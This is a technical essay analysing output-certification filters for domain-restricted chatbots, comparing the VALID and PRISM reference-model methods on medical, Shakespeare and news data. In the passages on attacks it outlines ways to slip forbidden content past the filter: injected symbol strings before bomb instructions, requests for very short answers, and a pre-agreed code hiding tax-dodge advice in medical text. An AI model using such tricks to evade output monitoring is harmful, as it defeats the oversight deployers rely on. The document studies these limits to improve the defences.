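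Emde and colleagues use the test set to choose the threshold, setting it so that the largest bound in the set equals the desired $\varepsilon$. The statement still holds, because the answer that determines the threshold is the most extreme of 1,000 random draws, and the chance that all 1,000 miss the worst 0.3% of the source is still about 5%. It would not hold if the deployer had also trained the reference model on those answers.

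The statement offers less assurance against an attacker, who doesn't pick forbidden answers at random. Three answers in a thousand may have bounds close to 1, and a persistent attacker will look for those. The statement also applies only to answers from the same source as the sample. It may not hold for tax-fraud plans, which differ from answers to general-knowledge questions in vocabulary and usually in length.

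Short answers have the weakest bounds. On the medical data, Emde and colleagues focus on answers of at least 10 tokens, partly to avoid ambiguous ones. They argue that modern language models are wordy, so real answers should normally be longer than that. This is fair for ordinary use, but an attacker can ask for a short reply. With the invented figures from above, a reference probability of 0.01 per token and $k = 5.35$, a five-token answer has a certificate of only about 1%, and an answer needs 26 tokens to get below one in ten billion.

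Even among longer answers, the certificate depends partly on length. The forbidden answers in the medical experiment, which came from SQuAD, were mostly shorter than the medical ones, and the two groups' certificates overlapped considerably. Emde and colleagues then resampled both groups to have the same mix of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens. The certificates became tighter for the forbidden answers and looser for the medical ones, as a deployer would want, so the overlap in the original data had made the filter look worse than it was. Two deployers with identical filters could therefore report very different certificates if one tested paragraphs and the other single sentences.

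A test set of natural answers is also unlikely to include texts that an attacker has designed to fool the reference model. Emde and colleagues discuss a prompt that tells the main model to repeat a string of odd symbols and then explain how to build a bomb. The reference model doesn't receive the prompt, but it would receive the symbols as part of the answer, and they might raise the probability it gives to the bomb instructions.

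Emde and colleagues reply that the attacker would have to find the right symbols without seeing the reference model's scores. They add that a reference model trained on no bomb-making text is extremely unlikely to produce coherent instructions. But the attack only requires the reference model to give a higher score to text that the main model has written. The theorem still bounds the complete text, symbols included, but a deployer who has scored only the plain instructions doesn't know that bound.

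### Answers that depend on the question

Whether an answer should be forbidden can depend on the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax advice. "Once a year." is a good answer when a user asks how often a tax report is due, but it is off-topic and terrible advice when a user asks how often to shower. The reference model scores the answer without the question, so the score is the same in both cases.

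A better reference model wouldn't solve this, because the forbidden set has the same limitation as the filter: it contains answers without their questions. If the deployer puts "Once a year." in the set and gives it a tight certificate, the chatbot can no longer reliably tell people when their tax report is due. If the deployer leaves it out, the certificate doesn't cover the advice about showers. The ambiguous answers that Emde and colleagues removed from SQuAD by hand raised the same problem in the test data.

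They suggest training the main model to be as explicit as possible. It would then reply "You should shower once a year", and a reference model trained on tax advice would give the word "shower" a low probability. Zhang and colleagues, whose method inherits the problem, think this would solve part of it. They leave a certificate that takes the question into account for future work.

Explicit answers would probably help with ordinary users. Against an attacker, this fix is weaker than the rest of the system, because it relies on a habit the main model learned in training, and jailbreaks are good at breaking such habits. A user could ask for an answer in three words, or could agree on a code with the model, such as a sentence about asthma for "yes" and one about eczema for "no". If the user then asked whether a tax dodge was likely to work, the answer would be ordinary medical text, which the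 filter ought to accept.

### False answers on the permitted subject

A certificate for off-topic answers also places no limit on wrong answers about medicine. These may be the more serious risk for a health service, because a wrong dose recommendation can injure a patient, whereas an off-topic love poem wastes some money.

The filter would have trouble separating false medical statements from true ones, even if the deployer added the false ones to the forbidden set. For example, "Adults should take this medicine with alcohol" and "Adults should not take this medicine with alcohol" differ by one common word, so a reference model is likely to give them similar probabilities, and their certificates will be similar too. A threshold high enough to let the true sentence through will probably let the false one through as well.

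Emde and colleagues concede that their reference models have a limited grasp of meaning and in most cases may be unable to tell apart similar sentences that say opposite things. They therefore describe the method as shushing a model rather than aligning it, meaning it can keep the model quiet about other subjects but can't make it behave well on its own. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a pretrained reference model does better on false medical explanations, but even a perfect score on that test would be a measured detection rate, not a guarantee. The health service would still need another way to check that the medical advice is correct.

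## How does the threshold trade tightness against wrongly rejected answers?

In the medical experiments by Emde and colleagues, the threshold $k$ that best separated good answers from the rest rejected 1% of the good answers, while the threshold needed for a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ rejected 15%. A deployer can choose $k$ for the best separation and accept whatever certificate results, or fix the certificate first and accept the false rejections.

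### The experiments behind the numbers

The main model in the medical experiments was Llama-3-8B, Meta's general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. The reference model had 184 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an older language model. Emde and colleagues trained it from scratch on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with written answers, which has about 200,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. They then trained it further on Llama-3-8B's answers to PubMedQA questions, because it would have to score such text in use. The PubMedQA test answers represented the permitted subject, and answers from SQuAD were the forbidden set.

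They ran two other experiments with a smaller main model, Gemma-2-2b. In one, the permitted subject was Shakespeare's plays, and the forbidden texts included film reviews and an old Bible, which they added because its language is close to Shakespeare's. In the other, the permitted subject was computer science news from the 20NG collection, and the forbidden texts included the collection's other categories. Each test text in both experiments had a 128-token prompt followed by a 128-token answer, whereas the medical answers varied in length.

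Most of the published results use one draw and answers taken from the datasets, so the filter was judging text that people had written.

### Choosing the threshold that separates best

Youden's J is a statistic for rating diagnostic tests. For a filter, it is the share of forbidden answers rejected minus the share of good answers rejected. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that rejects answers at random scores about 0. A developer finds the best threshold by computing J for many values of $k$ and picking the $k$ with the highest J.

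On the medical data, J was highest at $k = 5.35$, where it reached 0.98 (99% minus 1%). The test set has only 1,000 good answers, so 1% is about ten wrongly rejected answers, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.8%. Emde and colleagues also appear to have chosen this threshold on the same answers they used to evaluate it, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new data. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing $k$ on a separate validation set.

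J gives both error rates equal weight, however many answers of each kind the system produces. Suppose a health chatbot receives a million requests and 1,000 are off-topic. With the error rates above, the filter would reject about 10,000 legitimate answers and let through about 10 off-topic ones. A deployer who thinks this is too many rejections should choose a higher threshold than the one chosen using J.

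J also doesn't measure how tight the certificates are. A threshold can sort the test answers almost perfectly and still leave some of them with a large bound. Emde and colleagues warn that the threshold that separates the answers best may not give tight certificates.

### Working back from a required certificate

A deployer who starts from an acceptable $\varepsilon$ instead looks for settings that satisfy

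$$\max_{y \in F} \left\{ kN + \log T + \log G(y) \right\} = \log \varepsilon$$

where $F$ is the test set of forbidden answers. The expression in braces is the logarithm of the certified bound for one answer. The deployer raises $k$ until the largest bound in the test set reaches $\varepsilon$.

It's easier to see which answer matters if we solve for $k$ one answer at a time. With $\bar{g}$ as the reference model's average probability per token, a forbidden answer of $N$ tokens meets the target only if

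$$k \le \log_2 \frac{1}{\bar{g}} - \frac{\log_2 (T/\varepsilon)}{N}$$

The first term measures how improbable each token is under the reference model, in bits. The second is the number of bits the certificate requires, divided by the number of tokens. With one draw, a certificate of $10^{-5}$ requires 16.6 bits and one of $10^{-10}$ requires 33.2 bits. The second term is therefore larger for short answers, which have fewer tokens to divide these bits among.

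The table gives the highest permissible $k$ for five invented forbidden answers, with logarithms in base 2.

| Length of forbidden answer | Reference model, per token | Highest $k$ for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | Highest $k$ for $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.01 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 10 tokens | 0.01 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 30 tokens | 0.01 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
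| 30 tokens | 0.05 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The system has a single threshold, so the lowest value in a column applies to every answer. If all five answers were in the test set, the five-token answer would set $k$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$, $k$ would fall to 0, and the filter would reject any answer to which the main model assigned a higher probability than the reference model did, so almost no good answer would pass. Without the five-token answer, the last row sets the threshold, because the reference model scores its wording as more like permitted text.

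When Emde and colleagues dropped medical test answers of fewer than 10 tokens, they therefore also removed the answers most likely to lower the threshold. A deployer could make this omission safe by having the filter reject every answer that short. The bound for those answers would then be zero, because the system could never return them, but the chatbot would have to answer in full sentences.

A single odd text can have the same effect as a short one. Some forbidden texts in the 20NG data were just a phrase, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", repeated over and over. Both models gave these texts the highest probabilities, presumably because each repetition makes the next easy to predict. Emde and colleagues considered them meaningless, so for this dataset they replaced the maximum with the 99.99th percentile. That is sensible, because nobody would attack a chatbot to get such a text. But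 a percentile drops the highest values even when they come from meaningful texts, so the result is no longer a domain certificate for the whole test set. Removing the meaningless texts by hand and then taking the true maximum would be cleaner.

### What each choice cost on the medical data

| How the threshold was set | Good answers rejected | Reported tightness on forbidden answers |
|---|---|---|
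| Best separation, $k = 5.35$ | 1% | Median constriction ratio of $10^{19}$ |
| Fixed false rejection rate | 10% | 95% of atomic certificates below $10^{-10}$; median constriction ratio of about $10^{24}$ |
| Fixed domain certificate | 15% | Largest atomic certificate $10^{-5}$ |

The middle row describes the 95% of forbidden answers with the tightest bounds, while the last row describes the single worst answer. This is why the last row seems to have the weaker certificate despite its stricter filter. A lower threshold tightens every bound, so the domain certificate at 10% false rejection must be looser than $10^{-5}$, even though most of the individual bounds are at least 100,000 times tighter than that.

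A deployer who quotes the figure of $10^{-10}$ should therefore add that it leaves out one forbidden answer in twenty.

Emde and colleagues report even larger constriction ratios for Shakespeare and 20NG, with a median of about $10^{60}$ for 20NG at the best-separating threshold. Answer length probably explains part of the difference from the medical data, because the ratio compounds with each token and all the 20NG answers were 128 tokens long.

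### Dividing by length makes a better classifier

The log ratio grows with the answer's length $N$, so the filter in effect divides it by $N$ before comparing it with $k$. Emde and colleagues found that a single straight line separated medical answers from others well when Llama-3-8B generated the answers.

Dividing the log ratio by the answer's length removes its trend with length, but a short answer has so few tokens that one unusual word can still push the average across the threshold. Suppose the log ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 3 bits, and averages 1 bit in permitted text and 3.32 bits in forbidden text. With $k = 2$, the filter would wrongly reject about 15% of good 10-token answers and accept about 8% of forbidden ones. At 100 tokens, it would wrongly reject only about one good answer in 2,300.

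Emde and colleagues propose replacing $kN$ with a learned function of length. This function could either sort answers better or tighten the certificate, but these aims need different functions. To sort well, the filter has to be more lenient with short answers. In the example with noise, a filter that rejects 1% of good answers at every length needs a threshold of 3.2 bits per token for 10-token answers and 1.7 for 100-token answers. A tight certificate instead requires the filter to be stricter with short answers, as the table of invented answers showed.

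A function designed for the certificate could still be useful. With a single $k$, a 10-token forbidden answer forces a low threshold on every 100-token answer, although the long ones could meet the same $\varepsilon$ with a higher threshold. In the medical data, the good answers were mostly longer than the forbidden ones, so a function that relaxed the threshold for long answers might let many more good ones through without raising $\varepsilon$. The filter would also accept more long forbidden answers. Each one's bound would meet the target, but a user could still get one of them in some wording. I therefore expect a learned function to help most where forbidden answers are short and permitted ones are long, but nobody has published a test of this.

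### Benchmark scores under a certificate

Emde and colleagues scored the medical system on standard benchmarks at a fixed $\varepsilon$, using two separate checks for each question. They did this because a false rejection rate doesn't measure how often the filtered system gives the right answer.

On PubMedQA, the first check prompts the main model with a background passage and a question, and counts as its answer whichever of "yes", "no" and "maybe" the model assigns the highest probability. The second check tests whether the filter accepts the dataset's long written answer at the threshold for the chosen $\varepsilon$. The system scores a point only if the model picked the correct option and the filter accepted the written answer.

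| Benchmark | No filter | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 73.4% | – | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| MMLU-Med | – | 37.1% | – | 14.1% |

Dividing the PubMedQA scores by 73.4% isolates the filter's effect. Among the questions the model got right, the filter rejected the written answer 9% of the time at $10^{-5}$ and 35% of the time at $10^{-10}$. At the recommended $10^{-9}$, the rejection rate is probably closer to 35% than to 9%.

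The 9% is lower than the 15% false rejection rate at the same $\varepsilon$, although both come from PubMedQA. The paper does not explain the gap. The benchmark figure covers only questions that the model answered correctly, and the prompts included background passages, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

Splitting the test in two means the filter doesn't have to judge a bare "yes", which could answer a question on any subject. But the benchmark never tests an answer that a patient would receive. The model picks an option without writing an explanation, and the filter judges an explanation that the model didn't write. If the model picked "yes" and then wrote a poor explanation, or wrote a good one that the filter rejected, the score wouldn't reflect either failure.

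An abstention also lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does. For a health service, "I can't answer that" is usually much better than bad advice, so a drop from 73.4% to 66.7% that comes entirely from abstentions is less serious than the same drop caused by errors.

The results on MMLU-Med were much worse. This is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical and related categories of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The filter judges the text of the correct option, such as "It is a cause of ophthalmoplegia" for a question about Graves' disease. The score was only 37.1% at $\varepsilon = 1$, a certificate that rules nothing out, and 14.1% at $10^{-10}$. Random guessing among four options would score 25% without a filter. (Emde and colleagues had published erroneous MMLU results in an earlier version of the paper, and these are the corrected ones.)

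They attribute the poor scores to a mismatch between the benchmark and the reference model's training data. Under the reference model, many MMLU-Med answers score about as well as PubMedQA answers, but a long tail scores as badly as the forbidden ones. They believe training the reference model on questions and answers in the MMLU style would help considerably. That seems likely, but it also means a health service can't assume that a reference model trained on research questions will accept answers to patients' questions. Even on PubMedQA, Zhang and colleagues obtained a certified score of only 31.8% at $10^{-5}$ when they reran the published reference model, probably because they used a different set of forbidden answers.

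The MMLU-Med results allow a rough estimate of the domain certificate at $k = 5.35$, which the paper doesn't report. The score was 37% both at $\varepsilon = 1$ and at the threshold where forbidden answers had a median constriction ratio of $10^{20}$, so these are about the same threshold. At $k = 5.35$ the median was $10^{19}$, so that threshold is slightly looser and its domain certificate should be about 1 or worse. This estimate relies on rounded figures and assumes that both analyses used the same forbidden answers. If it is right, the filter at $k = 5.35$ is a good classifier, with rates of 1% and 99%, and gives useful bounds on most individual answers, but its domain certificate is vacuous.

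### Answers that the model writes itself

In their medical tests, Emde and colleagues first ran the filter on the datasets' own answers, which have reliable labels. They then gave Llama-3-8B the questions from both datasets and ran the filter on its replies. This second test is closer to real use, because a deployed filter judges text from the main model. Its labels are less reliable, however, because a reply to a geography question counts as forbidden even if the model changed the subject to something harmless.

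The table shows the paper's results for the 184-million-parameter reference model. The middle column gives the base-10 logarithm of the constriction ratio for forbidden answers, so 33 means a ratio of $10^{33}$. With one draw, the filter rejects an answer exactly when the ratio is above 1, which means its logarithm is above 0. The last column applies this rule and is not in the paper.

| Good answers rejected | Constriction ratio, log base 10 (10th percentile / median / 90th percentile) | Forbidden answers accepted |
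|---|---|---|
| 1% | −198 / −10 / 43 | More than half |
| 5% | −42 / 18 / 162 | Between 10% and 50% |
| 10% | −8 / 33 / 229 | Between 10% and 50% |
| 20% | 3 / 50 / 302 | Fewer than 10% |
| 50% | 15 / 89 / 477 | Fewer than 10% |

On the datasets' own answers, a threshold that rejected 1% of good answers let through only 1% of forbidden ones. On generated answers, a threshold with the same false rejection rate let through more than half of the forbidden ones. The filter had to reject between 10% and 20% of good answers to block 90% of forbidden ones.

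Emde and colleagues describe the results for generated answers as in line with the earlier ones, and report that the best classification came at a median constriction ratio of $10^{40}$. In their table, that ratio falls between the rows for 10% and 20% false rejection, so the threshold that best separates generated answers seems to reject at least ten times as many good answers as the one for dataset answers. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller change in the same direction. With the published reference model and a threshold chosen on dataset answers, false rejections rose from 2.7% to 9.4% when the main model wrote the answers.

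One likely reason is that a model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability. Its own answers then have a higher $L(y|x)$ than a person's answers to the same questions, and the log ratio rises if the reference model doesn't also assign them a higher probability. For some good answers, the ratio is so high that keeping false rejections at 1% requires a very high threshold, which also lets many forbidden answers through. The unreliable labels may also explain part of the result. Whatever the cause, a deployer should set the threshold using answers from the actual main model and treat the figures for $k = 5.35$ as optimistic.

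### Lower temperature

The medical experiments used a temperature of 1. At a lower temperature, the proof still holds if the filter scores answers with the adjusted probabilities, but the filter will reject more good answers.

An answer's log ratio per token is its average surprisal per token under the reference model minus its average under the main model. (Less probable tokens have higher surprisal, and a token with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits.) Suppose good answers average 5 bits per token under the reference model and 2 bits under the main model, so the log ratio is 3 and a threshold of 4 accepts them. If a lower temperature reduces the main model's average to 0.5 bits and leaves the reference model's unchanged, the log ratio rises to 4.5 and the filter rejects them. Raising the threshold by 1.5 bits would restore the old margin but loosen the bound on a 30-token answer by a factor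 of $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion.

At temperature 0, the main model gives its chosen answer a probability of 1. The filter can accept that answer only if its bound is at least 1, so every answer the system returns has a vacuous certificate. A deployer who wants deterministic replies and tight bounds on forbidden answers would need a reference model that yields a bound of at least 1 for good answers and a tiny bound for forbidden ones.

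Lowering the reference model's temperature as well may recover some of the loss, because its adjusted probabilities still don't depend on the prompt. Emde and colleagues tried this in a toy experiment where small models sorted lists of characters, with a temperature of 0.2 for the main model and 0.7 for the reference model. They found that it greatly improved both models' performance, but they did not test it on the medical data.

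### Hidden reasoning

Many newer models write long reasoning before the answer, and the user sees only the answer. Emde and colleagues did not test a model of this kind, but the theorem extends to such models.

Let $z$ be the reasoning, which the model writes with probability $L(z|x)$. The same answer could follow many different pieces of reasoning, so its total probability is a sum over all of them, which no filter can compute. The filter can instead treat the reasoning it has in front of it as part of the prompt, and accept the answer only if $L(y|x,z) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$. With one draw,

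$$M(y|x) \le \sum_z L(z|x) \cdot 2^{kN} G(y) = 2^{kN} G(y)$$

because the probabilities $L(z|x)$ add up to 1. The bound is the same as before, and $T$ draws multiply it by $T$ as usual. The reference model must not see the reasoning, since an attacker can influence it through the prompt.

Leaving the reasoning out of both scores would invalidate the proof. The main model might give an answer a probability of $10^{-20}$ without reasoning and 0.9 after reasoning. A filter that used the first probability could accept the answer, and the system would then return it far more often than the certificate allows.

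Reasoning before answering again leads to more false rejections, because the model then gives its answer a higher probability, which raises the log ratio. On average, the increase equals the number of bits of information that the reasoning carries about the answer. If the reasoning only determines which of 1,000 equally likely answers is right, the increase is about 10 bits, or a third of a bit per token for a 30-token answer. If the model drafts the whole answer in its reasoning and then copies it out, the answer is almost fully predictable, and the filter behaves as it does at temperature 0. In the earlier example, the log ratio would then rise from 3 bits per token to almost 5.

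A deployer could tell the model to reason without drafting its answer, or sample the final answer at a higher temperature to vary its wording. Both might reduce the problem, but a user's prompt could undo the instruction, and a higher temperature produces more odd word choices. The certification papers don't address how much reasoning sharpens answers in practice. Their published false rejection rates are probably lower than a reasoning model's would be.

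### Accepting some answers at random

Emde and colleagues think a random acceptance rule, similar to the one from Vyas and colleagues, might sort answers better than a hard cut-off. An answer that exceeds the limit would still get through with probability $2^{kN} G(y) / L(y|x)$.

The probability of accepting an answer that exceeds the threshold halves with each bit of excess, summed over the whole answer. A 30-token answer that exceeds the threshold by 0.1 bits per token is 3 bits over and has a one in eight chance of acceptance. If it exceeds the threshold by 1 bit per token, its chance is about one in a billion. An answer over the threshold therefore has a realistic chance of acceptance only if it is very close, and longer answers have to be closer per token.

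Suppose good answers are 30 tokens long, their log ratios per token follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bit, and the ordinary filter rejects 10% of them. The random rule would reject about 9.2%, or about 9.7% if the answers were 100 tokens long. The rule takes almost no compute to run, so a deployer might still want it, but a better reference model could move the log ratio of every good answer by one or more bits per token.

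## What makes a good reference model?

A good reference model gives permitted answers a high probability, so the filter accepts them at a low threshold, and forbidden answers a very low probability, so their bounds are tight. It doesn't need to be good at answering questions. In a toy sorting task, Emde and colleagues compared the main model with a small model trained like a reference model, except that it saw prompts as well as answers. The small model produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, and the main model 91% to 93%. A model as weak as the small one may still score answers well enough to filter them.

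### What a better reference can remove

Suppose patients send permitted prompts $x$ with fixed frequencies. Let $\bar{L}(y)$ be the main model's overall probability of giving answer $y$, averaged over those prompts. The average log ratio of the main model's answers then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{\bar{L}(y)}\right]}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\bar{L}(y)}{G(y)}\right]}_{\text{misfit}}$$

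The first part is the number of bits of information the prompt carries about the answer. The second measures how much the reference model differs from the main model's overall distribution of answers. It is never negative, and is zero only when $G$ equals $\bar{L}$. The identity is standard in information theory, but neither certification paper uses it.

For example, suppose patients ask ten equally common questions, and the main model has 1,000 equally likely wordings for each answer, with no overlap between questions. Each wording has a probability of 1/1,000 given its question and 1/10,000 overall, so the prompt carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If the reference model gives each wording a probability of only 1/80,000, the misfit adds 3 bits. A better reference model could remove those 3 bits, but the other 3.3 would remain because the reference model doesn't take the question as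 input.

The information part also puts a floor under the false rejection rate. For one draw, any reference model and any $c > 0$,

$$\text{false rejection rate} \ge \Pr\left[\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{\bar{L}(y)} > kN + c\right] - 2^{-c}$$

To see why, take an answer whose information exceeds the filter's allowance of $kN$ bits by more than $c$ bits. The filter can accept it only if $G(y)$ is more than $2^c$ times $\bar{L}(y)$. The accepted answers of this kind have a total probability of less than $2^{-c}$ under $\bar{L}$, because their probabilities under $G$ can't add up to more than 1. With $c = 7$, $2^{-c}$ is about 0.8%, so if 15% of good answers carry at least 7 bits more information than the filter allows, no reference model can bring false rejections below about 14%.

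At the published thresholds this floor is probably low. The average information can't exceed the entropy of the questions, which might be 60 bits if a typical question has 20 tokens with 3 bits each. Over a 40-token answer, that is 1.5 bits per token, below the threshold of 5.35 that best separated the medical answers. The floor matters more when a tight certificate requires a threshold near 1 or 2, or when prompts include long background passages.

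There is some evidence that misfit was large in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues retrained VALID's reference model from scratch on smaller samples of the medical data. The best threshold was 8.4 with 5,000 examples, 6.9 with 20,000, and 4.8 with the published reference, which was trained on about 200,000. The main model and the questions were the same each time, so the threshold probably fell because the reference fitted medical answers better.

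Detection did not improve, however. The reference trained on 5,000 examples caught 95.8% of forbidden answers and rejected 2.4% of good ones, while the published one caught 92.4% and rejected 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model trained from scratch needs far more data before it improves consistently. But the falling threshold suggests that the reference did get better at predicting medical text, and that it also assigned higher probability to forbidden text.

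Training a reference model only on permitted answers does little to make forbidden text less likely, even though the certificate depends on it being unlikely. Suppose the model gives 0.1% of its total probability to forbidden text. Moving all of that to permitted answers would raise their probabilities by 0.1%, which would lower the training loss by only about 0.001 bits per answer.

### Larger models trained from scratch

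Emde and colleagues tested whether a larger reference model helps by training two smaller versions of their medical one and running all three on answers written by Llama-3-8B. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the constriction ratio for forbidden answers, at thresholds that reject 10% or 20% of good answers.

| Reference model | 10% rejected: 10th percentile / median | 20% rejected: 10th percentile / median |
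|---|---|---|
| 27 million parameters | −29 / 24 | −3 / 43 |
| 60 million parameters | −11 / 35 | 1 / 57 |
| 184 million parameters | −8 / 33 | 3 / 50 |

The smallest model was clearly the worst. With 20% of good answers rejected, it still accepted more than a tenth of the forbidden answers, while the other two accepted less than a tenth.

The middle model had a higher median than the largest at every false rejection rate Emde and colleagues report. They speculate that the largest model began to overfit, memorising its training answers instead of learning what medical text is like in general. This is plausible, since they trained it for 50 passes over the medical data and another 50 over Llama's answers. But they trained only one model of each size and published no comparison of training and test loss, so the gap of two orders of magnitude could be an accident of one training run. The gap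 is also small compared with the spread among answers, which spans more than 200 orders of magnitude.

The 10th percentile is a better guide here than the median because it describes the forbidden answers that the filter handles worst. The largest model had the best 10th percentile at false rejection rates of 10% and above. It also needed a lower threshold for the same false rejection rate and gave better domain certificates. Emde and colleagues conclude that larger reference models tend to work better, but that the evidence isn't strong.

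They did not try a much larger specialised model, because few people train large language models on a single subject and a typical deployer couldn't afford to.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Zhang and colleagues build a more capable reference model with less compute. Their method, PRISM (PRetrained In-domain Score for Model certification), fine-tunes LLaMA-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, to favour permitted answers over forbidden ones.

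Fine-tuning is essential. Without it, LLaMA-3.2-1B did worse than guessing as a reference model. On answers that the main model wrote, its AUC (the probability that a random forbidden answer has a higher log ratio than a random permitted one) was 0.264, while guessing would give 0.5. A general model was trained on geography and tax law as well as medicine, so it gives forbidden text a high probability too. The log ratio then mostly reflects how much the question helps predict the answer and how much better the 8-billion-parameter model predicts the text. Both may be greater for technical medical answers.

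Accepting answers with high ratios instead of low ones would raise the AUC to 0.736. It would also invalidate the certificate, because the proof depends on rejecting answers that are much more probable under the main model than under the reference model.

The permitted training data were 20,000 answers from PubMedQA, a tenth of what VALID's reference used. The forbidden data were about 20,000 answers from SQuAD, ShareGPT (real conversations with ChatGPT) and a Magpie dataset (synthetic conversations written by Llama 3.1 70B). Forbidden examples are easy to collect, since any general chat dataset will do once the developer has removed the medical conversations. Training on them doesn't invalidate the proof, which holds for any score that doesn't depend on the prompt.

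Zhang and colleagues tried four loss functions, the quantities that training tries to make small. Gradient ascent (PRISM-GA) is the simplest:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{permitted}}[\log G(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{forbidden}}[\log G(y)]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for permitted answers, and the second rewards a low probability for forbidden ones. The second term has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling as forbidden answers become less probable. This training can damage the model, and Zhang and colleagues ran it for only one pass over the data.

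Negative preference optimisation (PRISM-NPO) limits the push. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, $G_0$, and replaces the second term with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forbidden}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{G(y)}{G_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

As a forbidden answer becomes less probable than it was under the frozen copy, the pressure to reduce it further fades. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the pressure falls to a tenth of its initial strength once the whole answer is about six trillion times less probable than at the start. For a 100-token answer, that reduction averages only about 0.4 bits per token.

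Direct preference optimisation (PRISM-DPO) trains on pairs, each with a random permitted answer $y_w$ and a random forbidden answer $y_l$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{G(y_w)}{G_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{G(y_l)}{G_0(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can make both less probable as long as the forbidden one's probability falls further. The misfit on permitted answers may therefore grow. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows, much as it does in NPO.

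Binary classification (PRISM-BC) replaces token probabilities with a single score for the whole answer. An added output layer computes the score, which training makes high for permitted answers and low for forbidden ones. The result is an ordinary classifier, which affects its certificate.

### How well the four versions detect off-topic answers

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results when Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, with new test questions from the same sources as the training data.

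| Reference model | Good answers rejected | Forbidden answers caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, unchanged | 7.4% | 8.7% | 0.264 |
| VALID, published | 9.4% | 90.5% | 0.959 |
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 8.7% | 91.4% | 0.964 |
| PRISM-GA | 3.1% | 97.6% | 0.993 |
| PRISM-NPO | 3.3% | 92.3% | 0.990 |
| PRISM-DPO | 5.8% | 95.0% | 0.984 |
| PRISM-BC | 8.6% | 98.5% | 0.983 |

(The 92.3% for NPO may be a misprint for 95.3%, which would fit the other published scores for that row.)

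PRISM-GA is a large improvement on VALID. It rejects a third as many good answers and misses 2.4% of forbidden ones instead of 9.5%. A health chatbot that received 100,000 legitimate requests would wrongly refuse about 3,100 of them instead of 9,400.

PRISM-BC catches the most forbidden answers but rejects 8.6% of good ones, almost as many as VALID. On the datasets' own answers, it caught every forbidden answer and rejected only 0.1% of good ones. This increase in rejected good answers is by far the largest among the seven. Zhang and colleagues attribute the general drop in performance to the difference between dataset answers and generated ones. For PRISM-BC, the training data may be a more specific cause. All the permitted examples were human-written answers from PubMedQA, while about 70% of the forbidden examples came from chatbots. A classifier trained on these could partly learn to recognise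 chatbot prose, and would then reject some good medical answers because Llama wrote them. If so, adding the main model's own medical answers to the permitted examples should help. Emde and colleagues did something similar when they trained their reference further on Llama's answers.

The improvement also holds on conversations from sources absent from PRISM's training data. On 1,000 non-medical conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real users' conversations with 25 models, PRISM-GA had an AUC of 0.996 and PRISM-BC 0.999, against 0.970 for the published VALID reference. The gap was smaller on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where PRISM-GA had an AUC of 0.996 and PRISM-BC 0.998, against 0.993 for the VALID reference.

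The certificates differed much more than the detection scores did. On the LMSYS conversations, VALID had to reject more than half of all good answers before its domain certificate became non-vacuous (below 1). Only PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC reached a non-vacuous certificate while rejecting fewer than 20% of good answers, and only PRISM-BC did so while rejecting fewer than 5%.

#### Mathematics and other subjects

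Zhang and colleagues noticed that VALID often misclassified mathematics as medicine, so they built a test of 900 mathematics questions. VALID caught 94.3% of the mathematics answers and rejected 6.4% of good answers. All four PRISM versions caught at least 99.7% of the mathematics answers and rejected at most 0.4% of good answers.

Llama-3-8B then wrote 100 mathematics problems disguised as medical stories. VALID caught 86% of these but rejected 17% of good answers. PRISM-BC made no errors. PRISM-GA caught every one and seems to have rejected about 0.6% of good answers. The published table gives 6%, but the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, fits only the lower figure. Some of the problems involved dosage calculations, which a health service might well want its chatbot to answer.

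These two tests overstate how well every method would work in deployment, because Zhang and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test set, while a deployed system has to use one threshold for everything. PRISM-BC's threshold was −1.1 on the plain problems and 12.8 on the disguised ones, and PRISM-GA's thresholds were 149.2 and 98.5. The value of 149.2 also shows a weakness in choosing thresholds by detection alone. When a reference separates the two groups by a wide margin, many thresholds sort the answers equally well, and a deployer should choose the lowest of these because it gives the tightest bounds.

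On Shakespeare, PRISM-BC again made no errors, and PRISM-GA caught 99.3% of forbidden texts without rejecting any good ones. VALID caught 95.2% and rejected 1.4% of good texts. Zhang and colleagues mention a test on code generation but published no results from it. Allowing more than one draw did not change how the methods ranked.

#### A different starting model and a weaker tie to it

PRISM-BC did as well with Qwen3-0.6B as the starting model as it did with LLaMA-3.2-1B. Zhang and colleagues say the same of PRISM-GA, but their table shows the Qwen version rejecting 10.4% of good answers, compared with 1.6% for the LLaMA version on the datasets' own answers. The Qwen version still had a higher median constriction ratio, so a deployer who looked only at that ratio would have picked the worse filter.

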